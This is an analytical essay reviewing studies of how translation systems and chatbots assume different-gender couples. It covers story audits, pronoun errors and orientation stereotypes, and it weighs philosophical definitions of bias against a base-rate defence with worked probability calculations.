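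The experiment also mixes dialogues that are clearly romantic with dialogues that are ambiguous. Some film couples propose marriage, while others argue about the car. Calling two men "friends" after a proposal contradicts the text, but after an argument it may be a fair guess. Sancheti and colleagues report one recall figure for both kinds of dialogue. They could separate the two by asking people to read the versions with "X" and "Y" and rate how clearly romantic each one is. A gap that remained in the most clearly romantic dialogues would be much stronger evidence of a failure to recognise same-gender couples.

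### Marriages in Wikipedia

Researchers can avoid ill-fitting sentences by using ones that people wrote about real marriages. In *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Neural Relation Extraction*, Gaut, Sun and colleagues (2019) did this for relation extraction, an older technology that turns sentences into database entries such as "Barack Obama, spouse, Michelle Obama". They trained eight versions of one system on sentences from Wikipedia and tested how well each found spouses, occupations, birth dates and birthplaces.

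All eight found spouses more reliably in articles about men. Recall was two to six points higher than in articles about women, even though marriage takes up a larger share of the sentences about women. The differences for birth dates and birthplaces were mostly smaller and less consistent.

Gaut and colleagues compared men with women, not different kinds of couple. Applied to couples, their result would even imply the reverse of Sancheti and colleagues' ranking, since the system read articles about men best and two married men would have two such articles. The test also used natural sentences from Wikipedia, whose editors write about men and women differently. Gaut and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the system treated similar sentences differently depending on gender or whether the sentences about women were harder.

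The researchers did find a likely cause. The training data had nearly three times as many sentences from articles about men as from articles about women. When they discarded enough sentences from the articles about men to balance the two, the gap for spouses almost disappeared. Same-gender couples are rare in most collections of text, so balancing the data might help with them too, but discarding most of the sentences about different-gender couples would leave much less training data.

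### When the text states the marriage

Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, gave four models 500 logic puzzles about family relationships, once in ordinary English and once with made-up words in place of "married", "parent" and "siblings". In one puzzle, Adam and Kevin are married, Iris is Kevin's parent and Adam is male. All four models correctly answered that Adam is Iris's "son-in-law" when the puzzle was in ordinary English.

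All the models failed when the puzzle used a made-up word defined as "married". Three answered "husband", which is Adam's relationship to Kevin, not to Iris, so even their mistake relied on the two men being married.

Pashby was studying vocabulary and chose this puzzle only as an illustration, so it can't show how often models get such marriages right. A model could also solve it by applying the rule that a man married to somebody's child is their son-in-law, whatever the child's gender. The puzzle is still a useful contrast to the film dialogues because it states the marriage outright. Marriage matters to the answer in 198 of the 500 puzzles. If enough of those include same-gender couples, comparing the models' accuracy on same-gender and different-gender couples would properly measure how well they handle each.

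### Guessing a user's gender from "my wife"

People often mention a partner to a chatbot without giving their own gender. A chatbot that treats a user with a wife as a man makes the same inference as a translator that writes "his" before "wife". ProText, a rewriting benchmark by Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, includes some examples of this inference.

The benchmark contains 640 short texts, mostly styled as messages and emails, written by 100 English speakers in Ireland, India and the United States. In April 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each text as journalism and, separately, to make it funnier. A journalist would normally refer to the writer of a message in the third person, so the journalism request pushes a model to choose a pronoun.

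One message announced, "Kelsey and I are getting married! I can't wait to call her my wife". In Gemini's funnier version, Kelsey had agreed to "make an honest man out of me", although nothing in the quoted message indicates that the author is a man. In another text, Eli Thompson cooks dinner "for the husband", and GPT-4o wrote that "her husband" arrived home. Eli is usually a man's name, so the word "husband" seems to have influenced the choice of pronoun more than the name did, much as it had more influence than the subject noun in the translations.

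The same models did not always make the assumption. When given a message from somebody who was about to call Joselyn "my wife", GPT-4o wrote that a local resident had announced "their engagement". Gemini described a customer buying a gift for "their husband".

Kotek and colleagues do not report how often the models made heteronormative errors. Errors outside the benchmark's main categories, including heteronormative ones, made up 2.2% of the data, but this figure also covers unrelated mistakes such as treating a singular "they" as a plural. It is also a share of all the texts, many of which mention no partner, so the rate among those that do could be much higher.

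When a text used "he" or "she" for its main character, the models got that person's gender wrong less than 5% of the time, and Kotek and colleagues report that these errors followed heteronormative assumptions. When a text used "they" or no pronoun, the models often supplied a gender, usually the stereotypical one. A woman who writes "my wife" and nothing else about herself also leaves her gender unstated, so a model may assume she is a man.

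Researchers could easily measure how often chatbots assume that a couple is different-gender. They could write a few hundred messages that are identical except for mentioning "my wife", "my husband" or "my partner", ask current chatbots to retell them in the third person, and count the pronouns. Some messages should also include a clue such as "as a woman", to test whether chatbots still make the assumption when the text contradicts it.

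### Replies to heteronormative language

Heteronormativity may also appear in what users write to a chatbot. For *HeteroCorpus*, Vásquez, Bel-Enguix and colleagues (2022) collected 7,265 English tweets containing words such as "wife", "husband" and "girl", for training software to detect heteronormative language. Three people labelled each tweet, and they classed 1,981 (27%) as heteronormative.

All three labellers agreed on only 65% of the tweets, and their agreement score was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The best of six classifiers was 72% accurate. A program that labelled no tweets heteronormative would be about as accurate, but would find none of the heteronormative tweets.

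The definition is partly responsible, because it covers gender roles as well as assumptions about couples. One tweet labelled heteronormative says that plenty of women find heavier men attractive, which doesn't imply that other women do. If trained labellers can't agree on which sentences are heteronormative, a dataset like this is a weak basis for judging chatbots. Counting wrong pronouns is narrower but much more reliable.

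*Guardrails, not Guidance* (Tint, 2025) used the tweets to test seven language models. Tint sent each model 250 heteronormative tweets and 250 others, and used a classifier to score the emotions in the replies. In a second test, the models answered 1,398 pairs of questions from Quora. The questions in each pair had the same meaning, but GPT-4o had judged one more heteronormative than the other.

On average, replies to heteronormative prompts were more neutral, by 0.28 standard deviations for the tweets and 0.20 for the questions, but two of the seven models gave less neutral replies to the heteronormative tweets. Tint suggests that heteronormative prompts trigger safety training, which leads models to give guarded or corrective answers. Some of the other figures are hard to believe. For example, Llama3.2's replies reportedly differed in gratitude by 4.88 standard deviations, which would mean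 the two sets of replies hardly overlapped.

The topics may also explain the guarded answers better than heteronormativity does. Tint's examples include "Why do people hate Hillary Clinton?" and a question about mental games that would make men like the user. A cautious model might avoid either question whether or not it treated different-gender couples as the default. Tint measured the tone of the replies, not whether they assumed that a user's partner was of a different gender. A reply could dispute a user's sweeping claim about wives and still make that assumption.

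## Audits of the couples that chatbots write about

Two audits, published in 2024 and 2026, found almost no same-gender couples in chatbots' stories when the prompt gave no hint of gender. In another experiment, a quarter of one model's stories were about same-gender couples.

### Love stories from 2023

Gillespie used two prompts about couples. One asked for a "happily ever after" love story, and the other for a story in which two people want to marry, their parents object, and the couple argues with them at a holiday gathering. In March and April 2023, Gillespie gave each prompt 50 times to ChatGPT, Google's Bard (now Gemini) and each of two modes of Microsoft's Bing AI. Bing refused the love story prompt twice, which left 198 love stories and 200 stories about objecting parents.

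| Gillespie's label for the couple | Love stories | Objecting parents |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 177 | 125 |
| Presumably straight | 20 | 46 |
| Undetermined | 0 | 28 |
| Queer | 1 | 1 |

A couple counted as "straight" if one character had masculine pronouns and the other had feminine ones. A couple was "presumably straight" if at least one character had no gendered pronoun but the names and plot resembled those of the straight stories. Undetermined couples had neither names nor pronouns. Gillespie kept these labels apart because treating every unclear couple as straight would repeat the chatbots' default. But he also thought that ambiguous couples do little for queer visibility, since hardly any readers would take them for same-gender couples.

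Two of the love stories featured a queer couple, and Bard wrote both. None of the 298 stories that ChatGPT and Bing wrote between them did. By comparison, three of the love stories ended with a character dying.

### A love story about a nurse

For *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model, for a realistic one-paragraph love story about a nurse. One condition used only this request. Four others also supplied the first words of the answer for the model to continue. Each condition produced 201 stories: 200 random samples and one written by always choosing the most likely next word.

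| Opening supplied | Nurse is a woman | Nurse is a man | Different-gender couple | Same-gender couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.726 | 0.017 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.917 | 0.023 | 0.949 | 0.033 |
| The same, plus "his partner" | 0.116 | 0.867 | 0.683 | 0.199 |
| The same, plus "her partner" | 0.992 | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.007 |
| The same, plus "their partner" | 0.791 | 0.035 | 0.899 | 0.007 |

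Three other models (Claude Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) judged the stories. Each judge answered four yes-or-no questions about each story, one for each column of scores. Before answering, it had to list the words that showed a character's gender or relationship, and it had to answer "no" if those words were ambiguous. A story's score in each column is the share of judges that answered "yes", and the table shows the averages.

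The 0.199 is therefore the share of the judges' answers that were "yes", or about 120 of the 603 answers that three judges gave on 201 stories. That could mean 40 stories that all three judges read as about two men, or 120 stories that only one judge read that way. The judges disagreed most in this condition, where Gemini identified same-gender couples most often and Opus least often. The zero in the first row is much clearer, because it means no judge found a same-gender couple in any story.

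"Her partner" leaves the partner's gender as open as "his partner" does, but it produced almost no couples of two women. Rios-Sialer concludes that the model associates male nurses with same-gender relationships. This is plausible because the stereotype is familiar, but the experiment included no other occupation. The model might associate "his partner" with gay men whatever their job. Repeating the test with an engineer would help distinguish these explanations.

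In some stories, the model made the nurse a woman even though the opening used "his". One begins with the nurse and his partner saying their vows, but soon mentions "her 6 AM shift" and "her uniforms". The nurse turns out to be Sarah, who is marrying Marcus. As in the translation of "la abogada", the text specifies the person's gender and the system overrides it. Two defaults may have contributed, since a female nurse with a male partner fits both the expectation that nurses are women and the expectation that couples are a man and a woman.

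### How few is too few

Gillespie declined to present his counts as statistics, because another 200 requests might have produced different numbers. A short calculation shows how much chance could matter. If every story had a 1% chance of featuring a same-gender couple, one would expect about 4 in 398 stories. The chance of getting 2 or fewer would be

0.99³⁹⁸ + 398 × 0.01 × 0.99³⁹⁷ + (398 × 397 / 2) × 0.01² × 0.99³⁹⁶ ≈ 0.02 + 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.24.

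The three terms are the chances of getting none, one and two. The same method works for other shares and for the 200 randomly sampled nurse stories that had no supplied opening.

| Assumed share of same-gender couples | Expected in Gillespie's 398 stories | Chance of 2 or fewer | Expected in 200 nurse stories | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 24% | 2 | 13% |
| 2% | 8 | 1.4% | 4 | 1.8% |
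| 5% | 20 | 1 in 3 million | 10 | 1 in 29,000 |

Neither audit can rule out that the systems wrote about same-gender couples 1% of the time, but 5% can be ruled out. Whether 2% can be ruled out depends on how one treats the unclear stories. Excluding the 94 that Gillespie labelled presumably straight or undetermined leaves 304 stories, and raises the chance of finding 2 or fewer about same-gender couples at a 2% rate from 1.4% to nearly 6%.

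The calculation also treats four chatbot settings as one system. Bard wrote 2 queer couples in 100 stories. That would not be very surprising even if its true share of queer couples were 5%, since it would then write 2 or fewer about 12% of the time. The other three settings wrote none in 298 stories. Even a true share of 1% is doubtful for them, since they would then write none only about 5% of the time. The calculation also cannot account for other weaknesses that Gillespie acknowledges, such as the possibility that the services adapted their answers to the account he used.

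Whether these shares are too low depends on the comparison. Rios-Sialer cites a Gallup survey in which 9.3% of US adults identified as LGBTQ+ in 2024. The share of same-gender couples must be lower, because many bisexual people have a partner of a different gender and some transgender people are straight. For nurses, Rios-Sialer calculates that at most 16% have a same-gender partner, based on a study in which 41.8% of male nurses and 12.0% of female nurses were lesbian, gay or bisexual. The nurses in that study were self-selected, and the calculation assumes that every lesbian, gay or bisexual nurse has a same-gender partner, so the true figure could be far below 16%. The shortage of male nurses in the stories is better established. About 13% of US nurses are men, but male nurses were almost absent from the stories with no supplied opening.

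The counts show that someone who asked one of these systems for a love story, without specifying the couple, would almost never have received one about two women or two men. Even if the share of same-gender couples in the stories closely matched their share in the population, that would not show that the stories were fair, and Gillespie doubts that any share could be called correct.

### A different result from the same month

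Chatbots' stories can also be compared with fiction that people write. For *Experimental narratives*, Beguš (2023) asked 250 American crowdworkers in 2019 to continue a story in which a human creates an artificial human. In one version the creator falls in love with the creation, and in the other a second human does. In March 2023 Beguš gave the same prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote 40 stories each.

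Same-gender relationships appeared in 7.3% of the human stories, in none of GPT-3.5's and in 10 of GPT-4's 40. Those GPT-4 stories were generated about two weeks before Gillespie began collecting stories. Bing's creative mode, which also ran on GPT-4, wrote 98 stories for Gillespie, and none included a queer couple, so GPT-4 did not write same-gender couples at the same rate for every prompt.

Microsoft had tuned its version of GPT-4 differently, but the prompts probably mattered too. "Happily ever after" suggests a fairy tale, and fairy tales usually end with a man and a woman marrying. A romance with an artificial human already departs from that convention. Eight of GPT-4's ten same-gender relationships came from the version of the prompt with a second human, which left the model to choose the genders of three characters.

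Ten stories are a small sample, and they may not all be independent, because GPT-4 once continued the plot of its previous story even though Beguš had opened a new chat. The human figure is also an imperfect benchmark for Gillespie's audit, because the crowdworkers were not writing ordinary love stories. If people responding to Gillespie's prompts wrote about same-gender couples 7.3% of the time, about 29 of 398 stories would feature such couples. Giving those prompts to human writers would test whether people write about them at that rate.

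*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) was a much larger audit, so it could measure small shares more precisely. It collected 500,000 short texts from five models in late 2023. Eight of its 50 scenarios concerned romantic partners, such as two Americans going on a date. Each scenario had two prompts, and each model answered each prompt 1,000 times, which makes 80,000 stories about couples. The researchers sorted the couples into six pairings of women, men and non-binary people, and concluded that the models' stories leave out queer people.

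Shieh and colleagues had too many stories to read by hand (80,000), so they trained a model to find the words that show a character's gender. About 98% of the genders it identified were correct, but even small errors can distort estimates of how often rare kinds of couples appear. If 1% of the stories were about same-gender couples and the model misread another 1% as such, the apparent share would double. A researcher can check for this by reading every story that the model marks as having a same-gender couple, which is feasible because there are so few.

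### Why the commonest couple crowds out the others

Gillespie avoided explaining the results, because several causes probably combine and an outsider sees only the output. The simplest cause is that same-gender couples are rare in the text models learn from, so a model that exactly copied the frequencies in that text would rarely write about them.

Filtering training text can make same-gender couples even rarer in it. Zhou's *Queer Bias in Natural Language Processing* describes a 2021 study in which Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web pages that developers use to train language models. They found that the filters meant to clean the collection were more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of racial or ethnic identity. The removed pages included some about same-sex relationships. *Queer People are People First* (2023) cites the same study as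 showing that the filters removed documents containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual".

It is harder to say how much such filtering affected the chatbots in the audits, because their makers do not publish their training data. A filter that reacts to the word "lesbian" would mostly remove texts that label the couple. Love stories often do not use such labels, so the filter would leave in a story that mentions a woman and her wife.

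The way a model chooses its words can reduce a small share further. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a setting called temperature determines how strongly the system favours the likelier ones. Suppose that a story has reached the point where a man meets his future partner, and the model gives a probability *p* to a man and 1 − *p* to a woman. At temperature *T*, the chance that it picks a man is

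*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)).

If *p* is 5%, the chance stays at 5% when *T* is 1, but falls to 1.5% when *T* is 0.7 and to 0.3% when *T* is 0.5. A system that always picks the likelier word would never write about two men. But low temperature cannot explain the nurse stories, because Rios-Sialer sampled them at a temperature of 1.

Rios-Sialer puts more weight on mode collapse, the tendency of a model to overproduce the most common patterns in its training data and drop the rest. Mode collapse may come partly from post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Rios-Sialer cites studies in which models produced less varied ideas after this stage. If raters slightly prefer familiar stories, a model could learn to write almost nothing else, even if no rater objects to same-gender couples.

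Post-training can also work against a stereotype. Gillespie also asked the chatbots for a biographical sketch of Riley, who had been bullied at school. They used "they" in 90 sketches and avoided pronouns entirely or almost entirely in 52. Bing even wrote "Rileyself". Gillespie attributes this to deliberate intervention by the companies. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of gender in AI-written animal stories, describes earlier research in which ChatGPT put unusually many women in some jobs associated with men, perhaps because of efforts to avoid bias. By spring 2023 at least some developers had apparently adjusted how their systems gendered individual characters, but those systems still made nearly every couple a man and a woman.

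Researchers could separate some of these causes by testing open models, whose developers often release versions from before and after post-training. If the earlier version wrote about same-gender couples 3% of the time and the later one almost never did, post-training would be the likely cause. If both almost never did, the training text would be a better explanation.

### When the prompt asks for a sexual orientation

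Models can show the opposite skew when they have to state a person's orientation. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models for 200-word descriptions of people, giving either a name or a label such as "Hispanic man". Each description had to include a sexual orientation, along with details such as occupation and religion. The model then had to choose "heterosexual", "homosexual" or "bisexual" on a form.

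GPT-4o mini portrayed 60% of people with common men's names as homosexual and 33% as bisexual. It portrayed 89% of people with women's names as bisexual and none as homosexual. The other three models also portrayed most people with these names as LGBTQ, a far higher share than in the US population.

The form may be partly responsible. Two of its three options are minority orientations, so a model choosing at random would make two-thirds of people LGBTQ. The researchers acknowledge that listing the options may have made models more likely to choose them. But random choice can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o mini's figures were well above two-thirds. The model also made nearly everyone politically liberal, including 99.8% of the men. The researchers suggest that the people who rate answers during post-training may favour both liberal views and sexual minorities.

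They also suggest that online texts mention LGBTQ people's orientation more often than other people's. Writers usually treat heterosexuality as the default, so they seldom mention it, and a biography that states its subject's orientation is probably about someone who isn't straight. The two skews could therefore have the same source, since a model trained on such texts could learn to write about a man and a woman when orientation isn't mentioned, and about a gay or bisexual person when it is.

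Small changes in wording greatly changed the share of people that GPT-4o mini portrayed as LGBTQ. The share was 82% when the prompt gave first names popular only among baby boomers, and 2% when it used the words "Baby Boomer" instead. It is therefore risky to infer a general preference from any one prompt, including Gillespie's.

The descriptions are also of individuals rather than couples. A bisexual woman may be married to a man, so a model that describes most women as bisexual could still give nearly all of them husbands. The study is good evidence that models include LGBTQ people in some kinds of text, but it doesn't contradict the finding that models rarely write about same-gender couples unprompted.

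### Couples on request

Users who want a same-gender couple can ask for one. When Gillespie requested a story about two men falling in love, the chatbots supplied it every time. Many people who use AI to write fiction are at least this specific. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that much of the fiction users request is fan fiction or erotica. These users may name both members of the couple and describe their personalities, how they treat each other and their clothes. Such requests leave the chatbot little to fill in by default, so audits with open prompts are a poor guide to what these users receive.

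But asking for queer characters can bring a different problem. In the 2026 version of *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar tested whether models write about a narrower range of subjects when a prompt mentions queerness. They gave four open models, including Qwen3.5, released the same year, prompts about everyday situations such as talking to a landlord, a doctor or a friend. Some prompts described a person as gay, lesbian, transgender or otherwise queer, some as straight or cisgender (not transgender), and some only as a man, woman or person.

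In one pair of replies, a model played a man answering a friend's question about holiday plans. As a cisgender man, he talked about a small gathering with his parents and siblings. As a gay man, he complained that his family didn't understand him and that an aunt had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". The researchers object to the pattern of queer people talking about conflict over their identity while everyone else talks about the holidays, though either reply is believable on its own.

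To measure it, they grouped the replies by topic and compared how often each topic came up for different groups. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of each topic for two groups, and *M* is the average of the two, their measure is

½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of shares departs from another. The result is zero if both groups discuss every topic equally often, and it grows as their topics diverge. Replies for queer people differed significantly from those for the other groups in every model and situation.

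Ghosal and colleagues also removed the identity words from some of the replies and asked LGBTQ people to guess whether each speaker was queer. They estimate that the speaker was still recognisable as queer in 38% of one model's queer replies and 74% of another's. These figures depend partly on a generous rule that counted the midpoint of the five-point scale as a guess of "queer". A reply can also reveal that a speaker is queer without stereotyping them. A gay man who mentions his boyfriend reveals his orientation, just as a straight man does when he mentions his wife, and a model that removed every such clue would make queer people less visible.

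The topics are therefore better evidence of narrowness than the guesses. They fit what Gillespie's chatbots wrote in 200 stories about parents who object to a couple. Only one story had a queer couple, and there the parents objected to the same-sex marriage. In the other 199, the couple's sexuality was never the problem. One story cannot establish a pattern, and many real parents do object for that reason, but a same-gender couple's parents could also worry about money or religion.

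The narrowing was weaker when the models wrote recommendation letters for students. These letters covered much the same subjects whether or not the student was queer.

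## Bias or ordinary error

Someone can accept all of these counts and still deny that the systems are biased. On this view, "the lawyer kissed his wife" is one of the many mistakes that translation software makes every day, and calling it bias wrongly treats a software error as wrongdoing.

### The case for ordinary error

Translation systems get many pronouns wrong, including in sentences that have nothing to do with couples. In Zahraei and Emami's test, Google Translate missed the right pronoun in 45% of the items where a clue determined which pronoun was right. Stewart and Mihalcea themselves call translation inherently noisy and say that it only sometimes produces systematic errors that reveal a bias.

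A system can learn to assume that couples are different-gender without anyone disliking gay people. Developers train it to make as few errors as possible across all its training text, so common sentences affect it more than rare ones. If 99 of every 100 people with wives in that text are men, the system can get 99 of the 100 pronouns right by always writing "his wife".

Some reliance on the common case is good engineering. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often choose a statistically biased method on purpose. Its answers lean in one direction on average, but they vary less when data are scarce, so it can be more reliable overall. A translator that favours familiar phrases will likewise handle typing errors better. If somebody types "la abogado", with a feminine article and a masculine noun, the system has to guess the intended gender,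 and the word "esposa" (wife) elsewhere in the text is a sensible clue.

As Johnson (2024) describes in *Varieties of Bias*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learning program cannot generalise to new cases without assumptions that go beyond its data. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has defended human rules of thumb on similar grounds, as quick methods that often do as well as careful deliberation.

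All this is a good defence of the engineers. Defending the output would also require showing that the services do about as badly on other sentences where the pronoun is equally hard to infer. Stewart and Mihalcea compared same-gender couples only with different-gender couples, where a system can get the pronoun right from the word for the partner alone. A better comparison would be "la abogada besó a su perro" ("the lawyer kissed her dog"), where only the noun and its article show the lawyer's gender. If a service wrote "his dog" half the time, it would be bad at inferring the pronoun from the noun. If it nearly always wrote "her dog", the word "wife" must be causing the mistake with same-gender couples.

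Stewart and Mihalcea did not run that test, but their results favour the second explanation. The services did far worse with "husband" and "wife" than with "fiancé" and "fiancée". The same job titles appeared with all these words, so difficulty with job titles can't explain the difference.

### What counts as bias

The dispute also depends on what "bias" means. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave an influential definition in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes a random glitch that spoils one person's credit record, which is unfair but not systematic. It also excludes a program that systematically refuses credit to people who consistently fail to repay, because the refusal isn't unfair.

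The mistranslation meets the first condition, since Amazon's service turned same-gender couples into different-gender ones and never did the reverse. The second condition is harder to judge. For Friedman and Nissenbaum, discrimination is unfair if it denies people a good, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. An accurate translation is a minor good, and the system denies it to the lawyer on the grounds that most people with wives are men. That would be a reasonable basis for guessing her gender if the sentence left it open, but the sentence specifies it.

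Danks and London prefer an older, neutral sense in which bias is any deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, they report that women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the United States, which is a statistical bias relative to the population. Whether it is also a moral bias depends on what the proportion ought to be and on why so few women do the job. The translation "his wife" deviates from the Spanish source and from a moral standard of treating couples equally, but it fits the usual pattern of English, where "his wife" is more common than "her wife". Danks and London therefore want anyone who alleges bias to name the standard.

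Biases also differ in their source. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh would learn local driving habits, so it might be unbiased there but biased for the rest of the country. A translation system trained on text in which women rarely have wives has a similar problem when a lesbian uses it to translate her biography.

Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, define bias partly in terms of error. If *Y* is the true value and *Ŷ* is the system's prediction, the error is

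*ε* = |*Y* − *Ŷ*|.

There is an error disparity if *ε* tends to be larger for one group than for another, whether or not the difference is intended or unfair. For a pronoun, the error is 0 if the system is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the average error is the error rate. Amazon's error rates were 0.49 for same-gender couples and 0 for different-gender couples, a clear disparity.

Shah and colleagues treat bias as a property of a system in a particular use, so the same translation service might be biased when translating biographies but not invoices. Defining bias by unequal errors has the drawback that a company could remove the disparity by making the service worse. If Amazon's service also got half of the pronouns wrong for different-gender couples, the disparity would almost vanish without anyone being better off.

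The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. Public Discourse (2023), reviewing Kelly's 2022 book, gives the example of a criminal court, which aims to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A court that sometimes fails because of faulty evidence makes mistakes without being biased, but one that fails because the judge presumes that defendants of one race are guilty is biased. A translation system that presumes that people with wives are men is more like the biased court.

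Kelly's definition of bias may cover too much. Johnson points out that someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" systematically departs from a norm, yet few people would call that bias. In *Bias*, a critical review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer imagines a basketball referee who consistently misapplies one rule, but equally often against both teams. This referee is incompetent rather than biased. The reviewer thinks being unbiased requires treating relevantly similar cases alike, which the referee does.

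A translation service that got the pronoun wrong equally often for all couples would be like the referee who treats both teams equally. Amazon's service was more like a referee whose bad calls all go against one team. Both Kelly and his critic could therefore call it biased, although they disagree about whether the first referee is.

Johnson defends a different account, the functional view, in which a bias is whatever leads a person or system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, people interpret what they see as if light comes from above. This usually helps them see depth correctly, but it also makes them see bumps and hollows in a flat picture with the right shading. Similarly, the assumption that people with wives are men gives the right pronoun for "el abogado" and the wrong one for "la abogada", so the same bias can produce both correct and incorrect translations.

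None of these definitions requires a choice between "bias" and "error". But Johnson describes a more traditional approach, which treats bias as someone's prejudiced belief. She imagines three evaluators who reject a woman's application to study mathematics: a man who has written books about women's inferior logical abilities, a woman who sincerely believes in equality but finds the applicant somehow unsuitable, and a program trained on data about past students. On the traditional approach, the man is the standard example of bias and the program hardly fits. Anyone who argues that the mistranslation can't be bias because nobody intended it is relying on something like this approach.

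| Account of bias | What makes a system biased | Is "his wife" for "la abogada" bias? | Can the same output be both bias and error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | It discriminates systematically and unfairly | Yes, if it is unreasonable to override the noun | Yes |
| Danks and London | It deviates from a stated standard | Yes, by the standard of the source text | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues | Its errors are larger for one group, or its outputs depart from a chosen ideal | Yes, because the error rates are unequal | Yes |
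| Kelly | It departs from a norm systematically | Yes | Yes, unless the error is random |
| Functional view | An assumption settles what the evidence leaves open | Yes, if such an assumption produced it | Yes |
| Prejudice or intent | Somebody holds a prejudiced belief | No | No |

### The base-rate defence

A defender of the system can still argue that its output was the best conclusion from the available evidence. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews holds that believing what the evidence supports is not bias, even if the evidence is misleading. People once had good evidence that the sun went round the earth, and they were wrong without being biased. If a feminine noun is weak evidence and wives are usually married to men, "his wife" might be an ordinary error of this kind.

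Bayes' rule, which combines a base rate with new evidence, can test this defence. Suppose that 1% of couples are same-gender and half of those are two women. Then 10,000 couples include 9,900 men with wives and 50 couples of two women, or 100 women with wives. Women are thus 1% of the people with wives. Suppose also that the system reads the gender of a noun correctly with probability *r*, whichever gender it is. If it reads the noun as feminine, the probability that "her wife" is right is

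0.01*r* / (0.01*r* + 0.99(1 − *r*)).

The first term in the denominator stands for women whose nouns the system reads correctly, and the second for men whose nouns it misreads. If *r* is 0.99, the two terms are equal:

0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0099) = 0.50.

A reading that is 99% reliable therefore leaves "her wife" and "his wife" equally likely, because the rare misreadings of men's nouns are as numerous as the correct readings of women's. If *r* is 0.999, the result is

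0.00999 / (0.00999 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.91.

The table compares two systems. One chooses "his" or "her" to match the noun's gender, and the other always writes "his" before "wife". The second system makes 100 errors in 10,000 sentences, all of them about women.

| Nouns read correctly | Probability that "her wife" is right after a feminine reading | Errors about 9,900 men if the system follows the noun | Errors about 100 women if the system follows the noun |
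|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 33% | 198 | 2 |
| 99% | 50% | 99 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 91% | about 10 | about 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 1 | about 0.01 |

Guessing that a person with a wife is a man therefore makes fewer errors than following the noun only if the system's rate of misreading nouns is higher than the share of women among people with wives. If that share is 1%, a system that misreads fewer than 1% of nouns should follow the noun.

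For clean typed text, a competent system should easily meet that standard. "La abogada" differs from "el abogado" in both the article and the ending, and a typing error is unlikely to change both. Suppose a system read each clue correctly only 99% of the time, and its mistakes were independent. If both clues were feminine, the probability of "her wife" would be 99%. The base-rate defence therefore fails for sentences like those Stewart and Mihalcea used.

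The defence is stronger if the text comes from a smudged scan or a poor speech recogniser. It is also a little stronger for the French "l'avocate", where only the final "e" shows that the lawyer is a woman. It holds completely for the Finnish "hän suuteli vaimoaan", which gives no evidence of the gender of the person kissing their wife. The probability therefore stays at the base rate, and "his wife" would be right 99% of the time on these assumptions.

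The services may have been so bad at using nouns that "his" was their best guess. They would then be at fault for failing to use clear evidence, which is hardly less serious. Amazon's service made no recorded errors on different-gender couples, so it could probably have given the noun some more weight without making mistakes about men with wives.

The choice of base rate also matters, because the share of same-gender couples in the population may differ from their share in the text that people translate, and is a poor guide to what any one user translates. When a lesbian translates letters about her own marriage, nearly every "esposa" in them refers to a woman's wife.

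### Few errors in total, many for one group

A system can make few errors overall but distribute them very unevenly. In 10,000 sentences about people with wives, 99% of whom are men, a system that always writes "his" makes 100 errors, all of them about women. A system that follows the noun, and reads 99% of nouns correctly, also makes 100 errors, but 99 of them are about men.

Freeman, Johnson and Stroessner (2024), in *Accuracy in social judgment does not exclude the potential for bias*, make a similar point about people. They were replying to the psychologist Joseph Cesario, who argued that bias research shows only that people use information they have learned is probabilistically accurate. Using simulations and experiments, they found that even probabilistically accurate responses regularly come with bias. Their evidence is about human judgement, but the comparison of the two translation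 systems shows that equal accuracy doesn't rule out unequal treatment in software either.

But unequal error rates can also result from sensible guesses. If the system reads only 98% of nouns correctly, always writing "his" gives the fewest errors, although it is wrong about every woman with a wife. Shah and colleagues would have to call this bias. The philosopher Brian Hedden has argued that a predictor can be fair without meeting most of the statistical criteria that researchers use, including equal error rates. Researchers responded on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website that his argument does not cover most machine learning, which uses data about many people to make predictions about another. They think the criteria could still be necessary for fairness in such cases. Translation seems to be one of them, since a system that writes "his wife" for the lawyer relies on data about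 other people's wives.

The two possible mistakes may also differ in cost. Suppose that it is *k* times as bad to turn a woman with a wife into a man as to turn a man with a wife into a woman. If *P* is the probability that "her wife" is right, the system should write "her" when

*k* > (1 − *P*) / *P*.

If the system reads 98% of nouns correctly, *P* is 0.33, so it should write "her" if the mistake about the woman is slightly more than twice as bad. If it reads only 90% correctly, that mistake would have to be more than 11 times as bad.

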